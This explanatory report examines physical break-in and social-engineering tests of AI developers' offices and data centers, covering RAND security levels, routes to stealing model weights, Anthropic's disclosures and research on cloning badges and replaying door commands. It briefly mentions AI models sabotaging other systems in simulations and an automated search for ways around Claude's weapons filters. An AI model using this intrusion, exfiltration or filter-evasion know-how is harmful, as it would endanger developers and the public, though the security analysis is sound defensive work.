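# Physical intrusion and social-engineering tests of AI offices and data centers

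## What the tests are and what an intruder could reach

A physical penetration test is an authorized attempt to enter a building or restricted area by getting past its locks, guards, badge checks or staff. A company pays testers to try what a burglar, spy or dismissed employee might try, and to record how far they got. Many of these tests involve some social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access or information. Companies also run remote tests that use only social engineering, in which testers send deceptive messages (phishing, or spear phishing when aimed at chosen people) or call employees under a false name (voice phishing). The false identity or story a tester uses, such as that of a repair technician, is called a pretext.

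An intruder would be most interested in an AI developer's model weights and research insights. The weights are the trained numerical parameters of an AI model, and anyone who holds them can run it. The research insights are the techniques and design knowledge behind the model. Where the developer keeps the weights and insights largely determines what a break-in test can show about their protection.

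In a covert test, the guards and staff being tested are not told in advance. A few people at the client know, because someone had to approve it. The surprise makes it possible to see whether a guard would stop a stranger. An escorted walk around the premises with a specialist costs less and finds weak locks well enough, but it doesn't test the guard's response.

Tests also differ in how much the testers know at the start. In a black-box test, the client gives them little more than the street address. In a white-box test, it also gives them building layouts, the technology in use and the weaknesses it already knows about. A gray-box test falls somewhere between. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems, says in its guide to physical penetration testing that inside information makes a test quicker and more thorough, but that a test without it is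 closer to a real attack. If testers get in with only an address, they have shown a weakness that any stranger could find. A failed attempt is stronger evidence of the building's security if the testers had the floor plans.

### One engagement from start to finish

A test begins with a conversation about what the client fears and wants to learn. This conversation produces the scope, which lists the sites and the types of test, and the rules of engagement, the written terms that set the places, methods and hours allowed. Before anybody goes near the building, ISACA says, the rules should settle whether testers stop once they are past the front desk or carry on to the server room, and whether they may try to get onto the network. The client also signs an authorization letter, which testers call the "Get Out of Jail Free" letter and carry to show police or guards that the client has permitted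 the test.

Reconnaissance starts with public information: maps, street photographs, job titles on LinkedIn, and pictures of company events in which somebody's badge is legible. The testers then watch the site to learn when cleaners, guards and deliveries come and go. A stranger could legally do all of this, but once the testers begin active probing, they may be breaking the law unless they have the client's explicit permission. For example, a tester might bring a parcel to the front desk mainly to see how the company handles visitors, or go through the rubbish to find out whether anybody is watching the camera above it.

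Testers combine a pretext with a way through the door. The simplest way is tailgating, which means entering a controlled door behind someone who has the right to open it. Badge cloning, which means copying the data on an access card so that a door reader accepts the copy, lets testers enter without an employee's help. Testers also pick locks or bypass latches. They customarily avoid damaging anything, and ISACA concedes that this leaves a gap, because a real attacker may be willing to break things. Its example is the 2022 attack on electrical substations in Moore County, North Carolina, in which gunfire cut off power to about 35,000 people.

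Once inside, testers need proof of access. Some clients let them leave with a document or a piece of equipment, while others prefer a photograph or just a line in the report. No AI developer is likely to let testers take out real model weights, so the proof will normally show where a tester stood but not what a thief could have done from there.

The report describes the entry and lists the weaknesses the testers found and used, sometimes sorted by department so that each can fix its own. Few widely recognized methods exist for physical tests, and testers adapt theirs from guides to network testing, so two firms' findings about two buildings may not be comparable. Penetration tests cost from about $4,000 for a small, simple client to more than $100,000 for a large, complicated one. ISACA writes for all kinds of organizations, including hospitals and banks, and the same stages would apply at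 an AI developer.

### Offices, data centers and people

An intruder in an AI developer's office could reach laptops and credentials, see screens and overhear conversations. The machines that store and run the model weights are in a data center, which is usually at a different site and often belongs to a cloud provider. Staff take what they know, and often a work laptop, to conferences, hotels and their homes, and an attacker can deceive them in any of those places.

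An intruder who enters the office is therefore still far from stealing the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on protective measures for AI developers from the nonprofit research organization RAND, lists keeping weights on servers and never on laptops among the fairly basic precautions. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes weights as uniquely defensible because terabyte-scale files are impossible to memorize or pass on by word of mouth, and harder than small files to smuggle out unnoticed. Size also hinders theft over a slow connection, but it is a poor defense against someone standing at the right machine, since a portable drive that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket.

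Research insights are less bulky. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to these insights, drawing on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts. It divides them into three groups, covering how to design and train a model, how to improve it after training, and how to run it cheaply or well. Some would take tens of thousands of lines of code to convey. Others are so compact that they could leak through an overheard phone call, a chat at a party or a glimpse of a screen. The experts saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. An intruder who spends twenty minutes on a research floor, reading whiteboards and listening, might learn something valuable without having to carry anything out.

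A thief who has the computers to run stolen weights can use them at once. A stolen insight doesn't provide a finished model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival who stole the method before its publication could have made each of their later models markedly more useful.

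An office break-in is thus fairly direct evidence about insights and only indirect evidence about weights.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

How secure a building needs to be depends on who might attack it. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It sets a security level for model weights against each class, SL1 to SL5, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The 2026 study reprints these definitions and applies the same five classes to insights.

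| Level | Attackers it should stop | Upper scale of one operation | Tests of staff and buildings that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | one person, several days, $1,000 | none |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | one capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | phishing drills on employees |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | ten professionals, several months, $1 million | penetration tests of physical access and facilities |
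| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | attempts on the physical protection around the weights, by a team with a record against foreign intelligence services |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | no further kind |

RAND groups insiders with syndicates in OC3 because stopping either takes about the same investment. Insiders have far less money and skill than a syndicate, but they already have access. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

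A $100,000 test costs a tenth of the budget RAND assumes for one operation by a crime syndicate, and a hundredth of the budget it assumes for a state-backed group. The comparison is rough because testers don't have to plan an escape, and a client may give them for free what a spy would have to buy. Even so, if testers get in on a small budget, any attacker with more money probably could too. A failed attempt is some evidence that the site can keep out opportunists and perhaps criminals, but very little evidence that it can keep out intelligence services.

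The levels rest on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies, and describes its benchmarks as aids to calibration, not a complete standard. The interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed more with each level above. Their estimates of feasibility varied widely for attacks through buildings and people but were similar for ordinary digital attacks. Break-in tests might in principle narrow that disagreement if developers published the results.

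### From the lobby to the weight store

Suppose an intruder walks into the lobby of an AI developer's office with a toolbox, pretending to be there to fix a broken air conditioner. The developer has adopted RAND's security measures up to SL3.

An intruder posing as a repairman first has to get past a guard at the front desk. RAND expects offices at SL2 and above to have guards, cameras and alarms, with card readers under the company's own control at the entrances to secure areas. The guard should call whoever supposedly ordered the repair, using a number from the company's directory. If the guard lets the intruder in, he still needs a badge, a copied badge or an employee willing to open the next door. The defense there is mostly training staff to challenge strangers and know whom to tell about them.

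On the office floor, the intruder looks for a way into the company's computers. Screens that lock after a minute of idleness (SL1) and encrypted disks (SL2) prevent the easy thefts. He may instead leave behind an ordinary-looking cable with a hidden chip for remote control, which sells for about $180. Computers that refuse unapproved devices (SL3) should block it. RAND recounts an older case in which attackers posing as overnight janitors at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui, a bank, attached keystroke recorders to its computers in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

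From SL2 up, an intruder who captures a password can do little with it alone, because every sensitive action also requires a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves the user's identity. The employee has to use the key again after a short interval. A compromised laptop is more useful to the intruder, since hidden software can wait until the rightful user has logged in.

Even so, that user probably has no direct access to the weights. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a channel with limited output, at most 50 work with them freely on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Everyone else uses the model through software that returns its answers but never its weights. At least two people must approve any change to that software. These controls should stop an attack that began in the lobby, and they don't depend on locks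 or guards.

The last obstacle is getting the data out. One of RAND's suggestions is to limit each approved researcher to one gigabyte of output a month and allow no more than 50 accounts. Copying a one-terabyte model would then take a single account more than 80 years, or all 50 together 20 months. But RAND advises developers to assume that a model's effective size is at least ten times smaller than its nominal size, because compressed copies work decently and a quarter of the weights of some models might already be dangerous. On that assumption, 50 captured accounts would need two months, and monitoring for unusual traffic would have to catch them within that time.

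An intruder who starts in the data center lobby faces fewer kinds of obstacle but more physical barriers. At SL3, every route from a public space to the machines passes at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints, and guards search the premises for intruders about once an hour. At SL4, neither one person nor two people together can reach the protected machines without further approval, and nobody may bring a phone, laptop or memory stick near them. If an intruder still reaches the rack and removes a drive, the data on it is encrypted and the keys are stored elsewhere. RAND considers this insufficient because an intruder at the machine can install something that waits for a legitimate user to unlock the data.

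A physical test normally covers only the beginning of either route. Testers who photograph an empty research floor have got past the front desk and the door, but they haven't tested the hardware keys, access lists or output limits. RAND assigns those later steps to other exercises. At SL3, an elite outside team receives employee credentials and tries to get further. At SL4, a team starts from the servers that hold the weights and tries to get information out. To test the whole route, a developer would have to combine these exercises, or at least start each one where the last ended.

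### Which attacks the tests exercise

The route through the lobby is one of many. RAND lists 38 attack vectors, separate techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorized code (four vectors)
- compromising existing credentials (four)
- undermining the access-control system (four)
- bypassing the main security system (three)
- attacks specific to AI (five)
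- unusual access to data or networks (three)
- unauthorized physical access (seven)
- supply-chain attacks (three)
- human intelligence, chiefly the recruitment, planting or coercion of people (five)

Physical and social-engineering tests cover seven of the 38 attack vectors on a generous count. Four are physical: reaching a sensitive machine directly, planting a portable device, getting at devices outside the office, and defeating electronic locks and cameras, which includes badge cloning. Two involve credentials: social engineering and passwords left on sticky notes. The seventh is eavesdropping. Ordinary tests leave out three other physical vectors: armed break-ins and military takeovers, which testers do not carry out, and opening up tamper-resistant chips, which is laboratory work.

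The tests do not cover four categories of attack at all: unauthorized code, flaws in the access-control system, attacks specific to AI, and the supply chain. A tester dressed as a cleaner shows whether guards check contractors, but not whether a criminal could corrupt the real cleaning firm. A building test finds ways around the main security system, such as a forgotten second copy of the weights, only by luck. RAND says that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. It also cites a collection of more than 20,000 reported data breaches in the United States, almost 12 percent of which involved some physical element, though the collection may define this differently from RAND.

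These tests are a better fit for the theft of insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 vectors in the same nine categories, six of them new. Testers could try four of the six fairly easily: looking over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee out in conversation, watching or listening from outside the premises, and doing the same from inside. The other two, leaks by former employees and the poisoning of training data so that a model gives secrets away, need other methods.

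Human intelligence gathering is the largest gap in these tests. The workshop participants ranked it as the most serious threat to insights, and they counted employees who talk too much at conferences as part of it. A tester can pose as the friendly stranger who encourages such an employee, but cannot reasonably blackmail a researcher or spend two years as a planted recruit to find out whether the company would notice.

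## What AI developers disclose and what standards require

An AI developer writing about intruders may name a threat it has considered, describe a control it has put in place, mention a test of that control, or report what the test found. A company can list burglary as a threat without hiring guards, or hire guards without testing whether they would stop a stranger, so outsiders need the test results to judge how well the guards work.

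Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published information about threats to its offices and the controls that protect them. It says it hires penetration testers but does not say whether they try to enter buildings. The evidence for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a brief mention by a security contractor.

### Anthropic's offices

Anthropic's security commitments come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of rules that requires stronger protection for more dangerous models. The policy long grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels. ASL-2 was the baseline, meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, and its measures included visitor logs and restricted access at offices. ASL-3 is for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It is meant to protect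 these models' weights against most attackers, including organized criminals and corporate spies.

Anthropic said in an October 2024 version of the policy that it would begin sweeping its offices for hidden devices, NBC Miami reported. A sweep can reveal that someone has left a microphone, but not how they got in or whether the front desk would stop the next person.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), lists six routes by which an attacker might reach the model's weights. One is physical attack, which covers breaking into offices to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment, and coercing employees into helping. The report lists phishing and device theft under another route, the compromise of employees' laptops and phones.

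The same report describes office controls in a single sentence, which lists layered office security, monitoring, guest management, and procedures for destroying storage media. "Layered" presumably means that a visitor passes more than one barrier, but Anthropic doesn't say how many barriers there are, who staffs them, or what a guard does when they can't verify a visitor's story. Anthropic says it summarizes such measures because space is short and security professionals already know them.

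Anthropic describes its digital controls in more detail, and several of them would matter to someone who had already got into an office. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten notable controls on the weights:

- Employees' computers run only software that Anthropic has approved in advance, however it reached the machine. This should stop a malicious program on a memory stick as well as one in an email.
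- Only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems that hold weights, so an intruder's own laptop should be useless there.
- Employees log in with hardware security keys, each tied to particular websites so that a fake login page can't use it.
- Employees with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.
- A second employee has to approve each request for access to the weights.
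- Systems reject sensitive operations that come from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid.
- Limits on outgoing data make it slower and more conspicuous to copy several terabytes.

The other three are restrictions on where employees can store weights, separation between networks, and central monitoring.

The rule on network locations could give an attacker a reason to enter a building. If the office network is among the approved locations, someone with a stolen login would have to log in from inside the office or through a machine there. A physical test could show whether an intruder could do this, if the rules of engagement let testers connect to the network.

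### What Anthropic says about its tests

Anthropic's ASL-3 report mentions security tests twice. While identifying threats, Anthropic used red-team exercises, in which specialists play the attacker, to find gaps in its controls. It also says it will keep hiring penetration testers and security red-teamers, who "probe our infrastructure and product for weaknesses" and simulate attacks on the company. "Infrastructure" could include buildings, but at a software company it more often means servers and networks. The report does not mention testers entering an office, cloning a badge or sending phishing messages to staff.

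This is only weak evidence that no such tests took place, because a company that describes its door locks in a few words might well leave out a test of them. But an outsider can't count the exercises as physical tests.

The only outcome Anthropic reports is that outside auditors reviewed its early design for ASL-3 and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also holds several security certifications that required audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. An auditor can confirm that a company keeps a visitor log without testing whether an intruder could get past the staff who keep it.

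AI developers also use "red-teaming" for attempts to make a model misbehave, so readers of these documents can easily misunderstand the word. One of Anthropic's goals for 2026 was "world-class internal red-teaming", which did not involve testing buildings. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety and security goals, Anthropic (2026) reported in October that it had completed this goal by building an automated system to look for ways around the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with outside participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays people for finding weaknesses. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system equaled or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons.

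Anthropic has published figures on how some of its defenses perform. In the February report, it disclosed that an AI monitor that watches for sabotage by other AI models caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks in an early evaluation. The equivalent figures for an office would be the number of attempted entries and the share that guards or staff stopped.

There is reason to keep such a figure private, since burglars could infer from a low one that they might get in through the lobby. Anthropic says that it redacts its public roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers. Its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, receive the complete version. Still, Anthropic could at least let outsiders know that its offices are tested. It could say, for example, that testers try to enter once a year, without revealing which door they used or whether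 they succeeded.

### Data centers in Anthropic's plans

Anthropic's recent plans include more work on digital defenses than on physical ones. In February 2026, it listed several ambitious security research projects it was considering, including a very small simulation of how its work would run under extreme security. In April, it chose the simulation as one of two projects to pursue. In the original roadmap, archived in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the simulation was to include isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and "commensurate physical security controls".

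In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from the middle of the month to the end of September so that the people involved could work on general security improvements. It also said early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments, measured how much they would slow its work, and listed the controls it would need. It had not focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work".

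The order makes some sense, since a company may want to know whether its researchers can work on an isolated network before paying to secure it physically. But isolation makes physical controls more important, because an attacker who can't reach the machines over the internet has to enter the building, recruit someone who works there or tamper with equipment before it arrives.

On October 19, 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of data centers to its goals. It said this matters more as it builds its own data centers and runs more of its software directly on the machines, without a cloud provider's software in between. The goal is part of a broad program of security improvements. Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of these improvements by July 1, 2027, so it could miss some and still meet its target.

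In the ASL-3 report, Anthropic also requires other companies that host its models to have security equivalent to its own. The measures it lists include penetration testing and protection against insiders. The list doesn't mention guards, locked server cages or tests of either, though it may not be complete.

### OpenAI's contractor

SpecterOps, a security company that studies how attackers move through an organization's computer systems, announced in April 2026 that it had joined an OpenAI program for security firms. The announcement listed OpenAI among the organizations whose red teams and defenders SpecterOps had worked with, but gave no dates, scope or results for that work (SpecterOps, 2026). The announcement is also marketing, so SpecterOps had a reason to mention a famous client.

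The methods it describes mostly concern what happens after an attacker gets in. In one example, a compromised developer account has permissions that expose secret credentials in the company's software build system. In another, someone with a help-desk role can obtain login tokens for other accounts. SpecterOps looks for chains of permissions like these, each reasonable by itself, that together lead to something valuable.

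This kind of work could show how much damage a successful pretext call might do. If an attacker persuades a help-desk employee to reset a password, the chain of permissions determines what the attacker can reach next. SpecterOps doesn't say that it made such calls to OpenAI's staff or tried to enter OpenAI's offices, so its announcement is evidence that the two companies work together, not that SpecterOps ran a physical or social-engineering test.

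### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

In November 2025, a public dispute broke out over which attackers Anthropic had promised to protect its model weights against. In version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams but excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as insiders who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The policy didn't make clear whether an insider had to work for Anthropic.

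This matters because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude in their data centers, and all three also develop AI models. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He reasoned as follows:

1. A promise to resist corporate espionage teams includes such teams at the three cloud companies.
2. Claude is available in so many of their regions that copies of its weights must sit in many ordinary data centers.
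3. If a senior executive approved the theft, the company's own team could get almost unlimited access to a machine, for example by altering the entry logs or quietly redirecting a new copy of Claude to a different machine.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka inferred the second step from public lists of regions and based the fourth on his view of how hard it is to defend a machine against someone who can open it up. In support, he cited an Anthropic paper that describes the protections a data center would need, most of which he believed were not yet standard practice.

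Habryka didn't think a theft was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50 percent, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year at about 6 percent. He complained that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver, but he didn't consider its use of cloud providers especially reckless.

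Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later said that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the complaint.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, called Habryka's scenario out of scope. He considered "insider" a natural word for anyone with authorized access, including people at a partner company, and pointed to a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He also doubted that these companies had teams dedicated to stealing from their partners. Given the models' current abilities, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought stopping most opportunistic thieves was enough to contain that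 threat.

Habryka replied that hardly anyone outside Anthropic would read the word that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while other readers had assumed it would exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed the larger number and said that people inside Anthropic would outnumber those outside it.

They then found that they meant different kinds of access. The policy refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, which could describe a technician who services the machines. In the same discussion, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Karnofsky explained that he had been thinking of people authorized to access the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the policy used the broader wording. On his reading, a technician with a key to the server room but no permission to use the weights is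 not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise would cover an attack by that technician.

Karnofsky accepted this consequence and said that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though the judgment wasn't his to make. Another participant argued that standing next to a server doesn't give anyone access to its data, because large cloud providers design their machines to keep out their own staff. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such designs, but neither side produced a test that would settle the disagreement.

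Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process model weights, but did not say whether the term includes other companies' employees.

Testers who start outside the fence can show whether a stranger could reach the servers. Testing whether a technician could steal the weights would require the developer and the provider to give a tester a valid badge, a believable reason to be there and time alone with a machine.

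### What the standards ask for

RAND recommends physical penetration tests at SL3 and above. It is a research organization, so its recommendations don't bind anyone unless a developer, customer or government adopts them.

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed RAND's report among the guidance it would follow "where appropriate", which left it free to skip the physical tests. Under the policy's audit clause, Anthropic was to develop plans for "periodic, broadly scoped, and independent testing with expert red-teamers" who had a strong reputation in the industry and recognition from competitive challenges. A broad scope could include attempts at physical entry. But the competitions where security testers earn recognition are mostly about hacking computers, so the drafters probably had network specialists in mind.

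The same policy expected Anthropic to protect the weights with physical security, among other measures, but did not specifically require anyone to test that security by trying to get in.

Version 3 replaced this policy on February 24, 2026. Anthropic kept the general aims of ASL-3 but dropped the detailed lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit unconditionally to following those recommendations on its own. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had kept almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model. Anthropic promises in its roadmap that its security protections will remain at least as rigorous as they were in February 2026. It hasn't published whether or how often its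 buildings are tested, so outsiders can't use that promise to check for a decline.

Anthropic also says that its security program draws on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls. Control CA-8 is penetration testing, and a separate enhancement to it covers facility penetration testing, in which testers try to get past the physical controls at a building's entrances. The catalog applies to federal agencies' systems, but a private company can choose which parts to use. A developer could therefore adopt CA-8, test only its networks and truthfully say that it follows the catalog. A customer or regulator would have to ask about the enhancement by name to find out whether the developer tests its buildings.

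| Source | Test it asks for | Whom it binds | Does it cover entry to buildings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL2 | phishing drills on employees | nobody | no |
| RAND, SL3 | penetration tests of physical access and facilities | nobody | yes |
| RAND, SL4 | attempts on the physical protection around the weights by a highly experienced team | nobody | yes |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | periodic, independent tests with a broad scope | Anthropic, by its own promise, until February 2026 | not specified |
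| NIST control CA-8 | penetration tests of chosen systems | federal agencies, for systems that need it | not by itself |
| NIST enhancement to CA-8 | facility penetration tests | organizations that select it or must apply it | yes |

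## Laboratory research on badges and door controllers

An access badge contains a chip and an antenna but usually no battery. When someone holds it within a few centimeters of the reader beside a door, the reader powers the chip by radio and gets a number from it. The reader sends the number to a controller, a small computer with a list of which badges may open which doors. If the number is on the list, the controller unlocks the door and logs the entry.

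An attacker can copy an access card, extract secret keys from the reader, record the card number on its way to the controller, or send a false command to unlock the door. Researchers have demonstrated all four attacks, mostly on products sold to offices, hotels and universities. One case comes from Google, an AI developer. Anthropic's one published sentence about its office controls doesn't name its card system, so outsiders can't tell which of these weaknesses its doors might have.

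### Cards that send a fixed number

The simplest badges send the same number to any reader that powers them. Older proximity cards from HID Global, a major maker of access systems, work this way. Haskins and Stevado explain in *Unlocking doors from half a continent away* (2023) that someone with a moment's access to such a card can copy its number onto a blank one. A copying device cost $41.50 on Amazon when they wrote. The reader can't distinguish the copy from the original because it receives only the number.

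A more advanced card is no safer if the doors ignore its security features. *Reverse Engineering and Security Evaluation of Commercial Tags for RFID-Based IoT Applications* (2024) describes a university card of the MIFARE Classic type, which protects its memory with secret keys, but this card still had the manufacturer's default keys. An intruder wouldn't have needed the keys anyway, because the campus doors checked only the card's serial number, which it sends to any reader. Silberschneider, Korak and Hutter (2013), in *Access Without Permission*, reported that the doors of a real office building also checked only the serial number.

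### Broken and shared keys

A more secure card releases its contents only to a reader that has the right secret key. This protection fails if the encryption is weak or if someone extracts a key that many cards share.

MIFARE Classic, a contactless card made by the chip company NXP, has weak encryption. The card encrypts data by combining it with a stream of bits that should look random. If the card uses the same stream twice, anyone who knows one of the two messages can work out the other. In *A Practical Attack on the MIFARE Classic* (2008), De Koning Gans, Hoepman and Garcia exploited the card's poor random numbers to recover the stream without the key, and then read the first section of the card's memory. They described MIFARE Classic as the most widely used contactless card on the market.

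The MIFARE Classic card was still popular sixteen years later, which Teuwen (2024), in *MIFARE Classic*, attributed to business inertia and the cost of replacement. Teuwen, then at the security company Quarkslab, studied a compatible chip that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released in 2020. The chip resisted every known attack that used only the card, but he found a hidden backdoor that opened with the same key on every chip of that type. With that key and a few minutes' access to a card, an attacker could recover all the keys the customer had set, even if every card had different ones.

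An older Fudan chip had a similar backdoor, and its key also worked on some old chips from NXP and Infineon. Quarkslab (2024) found the Fudan chips in hotels across the United States, Europe and India, and warned that many customers probably didn't know they had them. A company would have to test its cards to find out which chip they use, since the supplier's product name might not identify it.

HID introduced its iCLASS cards in 2002 to replace proximity cards, but all standard iCLASS cards and readers shared the same keys. Meriac (2010) extracted these keys but left them out of the paper, *Heart of Darkness*, to give customers time to switch to a more secure mode. Krebs on Security (2014), a security news site, explained that HID's readers contained the master key, so anyone who extracted it from one building's reader would have the key that protected thousands of other buildings. The site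 reported that most HID cards were still trivial to clone nearly four years after Meriac's paper.

HID also offered keys specific to each customer, which should have limited the damage. But Haskins and Stevado cite an estimate by other researchers that flaws in the cipher let an attacker clone a card with a customer-specific key in five seconds, compared with a day for a standard card.

The successor, iCLASS SE, also depends on keys that customers must protect. Installers set up its readers with configuration cards. CISA warned in *HID Global Reader Configuration Cards* (2024) that an attacker could read the keys on such a card and use them to make credentials. Its companion advisory, *HID Global Encoders* (2024), described a similar risk in devices that write cards. A configuration card that an installer forgot could therefore be more useful to an intruder than an employee's badge. According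 to the abstract of *High Intensity Deconstruction* (2024), a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference, most government agencies and Fortune 500 companies use iCLASS SE readers.

Fixing a flaw that many locks share can take years. ASIS's *Security Vulnerability Allows Attackers Unlock Hotel Rooms* reports that researchers told the lock maker dormakaba about such a flaw in September 2022, and that by March 2024 hotels had updated or replaced only 36 percent of the affected locks. Each hotel also had to reissue its keycards and upgrade its front-desk software. An AI developer with a few offices could probably move faster, though in a rented building it might need the landlord's help.

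### Cards that answer a fresh challenge

In the strongest common design, the card never transmits its secret key. The reader sends the card a random number, the card encrypts it with the key, and the reader checks the result. The demonstration system that Silberschneider and colleagues built used a 64-bit random number, which has about 18 quintillion possible values. An eavesdropper who records one answer can't reuse it, because the reader will almost certainly send a different number next time.

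A well-designed system also gives each card its own key, which it calculates from a site-wide master key and the card's serial number. Breaking one card then exposes only that card, but anyone who obtains the master key can calculate the key for every card.

Researchers know of no way to clone the best cards of this kind. Haskins and Stevado knew of none for HID's Seos card, and Přeučil, Oswald and Novotný (2026), in *MIFARE DESFire in Practice*, concluded the same about NXP's DESFire cards from the EV1 generation onward, provided the system uses their encryption. The failures in their survey came from the equipment and choices around the cards:

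| Year | System examined | Weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | access system with DESFire EV1 cards | a reader's memory exposed the master key | access to the contents of any card in the system |
| 2021 | Telenot's Complex compasX | the software generated predictable keys | a fake card in about three minutes |
| 2023 | system from a New Zealand company | a master key in the reader's software, and poor random numbers | a forged authentication in about three hours |
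| 2024 | system from a Czech company | all cards at a site shared a key | no break-in, but one stolen key would affect the whole site |

Přeučil and colleagues examined the Czech system themselves. They recommend that companies give every card a different key, keep the master key out of the readers, and set up alerts for repeated failed attempts at a door.

A strong cipher doesn't guarantee a secure card, either. In January 2026, Nye, Teuwen and colleagues reported attacks on several other NXP cards, including the MIFARE Ultralight C, in *BREAKMEIFYOUCAN!*. By overwriting parts of the card's key, they could reduce the unknown bits from 112 to 28 or fewer in certain real deployments. That leaves at most about 270 million possible keys, few enough to try them all with modest computing power. They drew particular attention to hotels. They did not study Seos or DESFire cards.

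### Relays, old cards and old wiring

An attacker who can't copy a card may still be able to use it from a distance. In a relay attack, one device near the employee's card and another at the door pass messages between the card and the door's reader. The real card produces the correct response to the reader's challenge, so the door opens without the attacker having to break the encryption.

Haskins and Stevado used a relay attack to open a door in their laboratory with a Seos card about 1,960 kilometers away. Within the same city, the attack always took less than a minute. They tested one card with two reader models and could not rule out that HID's newest readers have better defenses. A relay attack also requires one person near the employee while another is at the door, and it does not give the attacker a copy of the card to use later.

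Readers can defend against relays by timing the card's answer. A signal takes at least 13 milliseconds to travel 1,960 kilometers and back, but less than a billionth of a second to cross the few centimeters between a card and a reader. Haskins and Stevado found that their readers could be made to wait almost five seconds for an answer, and they recommended a much stricter limit. Newer DESFire cards include a distance check, which Přeučil and colleagues advise companies to turn on, although researchers have found weaknesses in it too. NCC Group, a security company, warned that relays can also defeat Bluetooth systems that unlock a door when a trusted device, such as a phone used as a badge, is nearby, including some systems in commercial buildings.

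Many companies also keep accepting old cards after they issue new ones. IPVM's *HID Standard Profile Makes 13.56 MHz SE / Seos As Vulnerable* (2023) argued that this leaves most HID readers open to a downgrade attack, in which an intruder presents a new card's identity in the old, easily copied format. HID replied that it knew of no security incidents involving the attack and recommended that customers disable old card types they no longer use. New cards may add little protection against a determined copier until a company disables the old types.

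The wiring behind the reader can also expose a badge number that the card encrypts. In *Breaking Access Controls With BLEKey*, Evenchick (2015) showed that Wiegand, a common wiring standard, carries the number to the controller unencrypted. His example message had 26 bits, including a site number and a card number. A device hidden at the reader could record that message and replay it later, whatever card the employee had used.

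A newer standard, OSDP, can encrypt this connection. But in *Badge of Shame Breaking into Secure Facilities with OSDP*, Petro and Vargas (2023) announced more than a dozen vulnerabilities and other problems in the standard, so a company that upgrades still has reason to test the wiring.

### Google's door controllers

In July 2017, David Tomaschik, a security engineer at Google, examined door equipment made by Software House, part of Johnson Controls. The badge readers connected to door modules, which exchanged messages with a controller over a network.

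The devices encrypted these messages with AES, a strong standard cipher, but Tomaschik (2017) found that they used a fixed key and the same starting value for every message. Identical commands therefore produced identical encrypted messages. An attacker on the network could record the message that opened a door and send it again without decrypting it. The devices had no other check on where a message came from, so an attacker with the key could also forge new commands.

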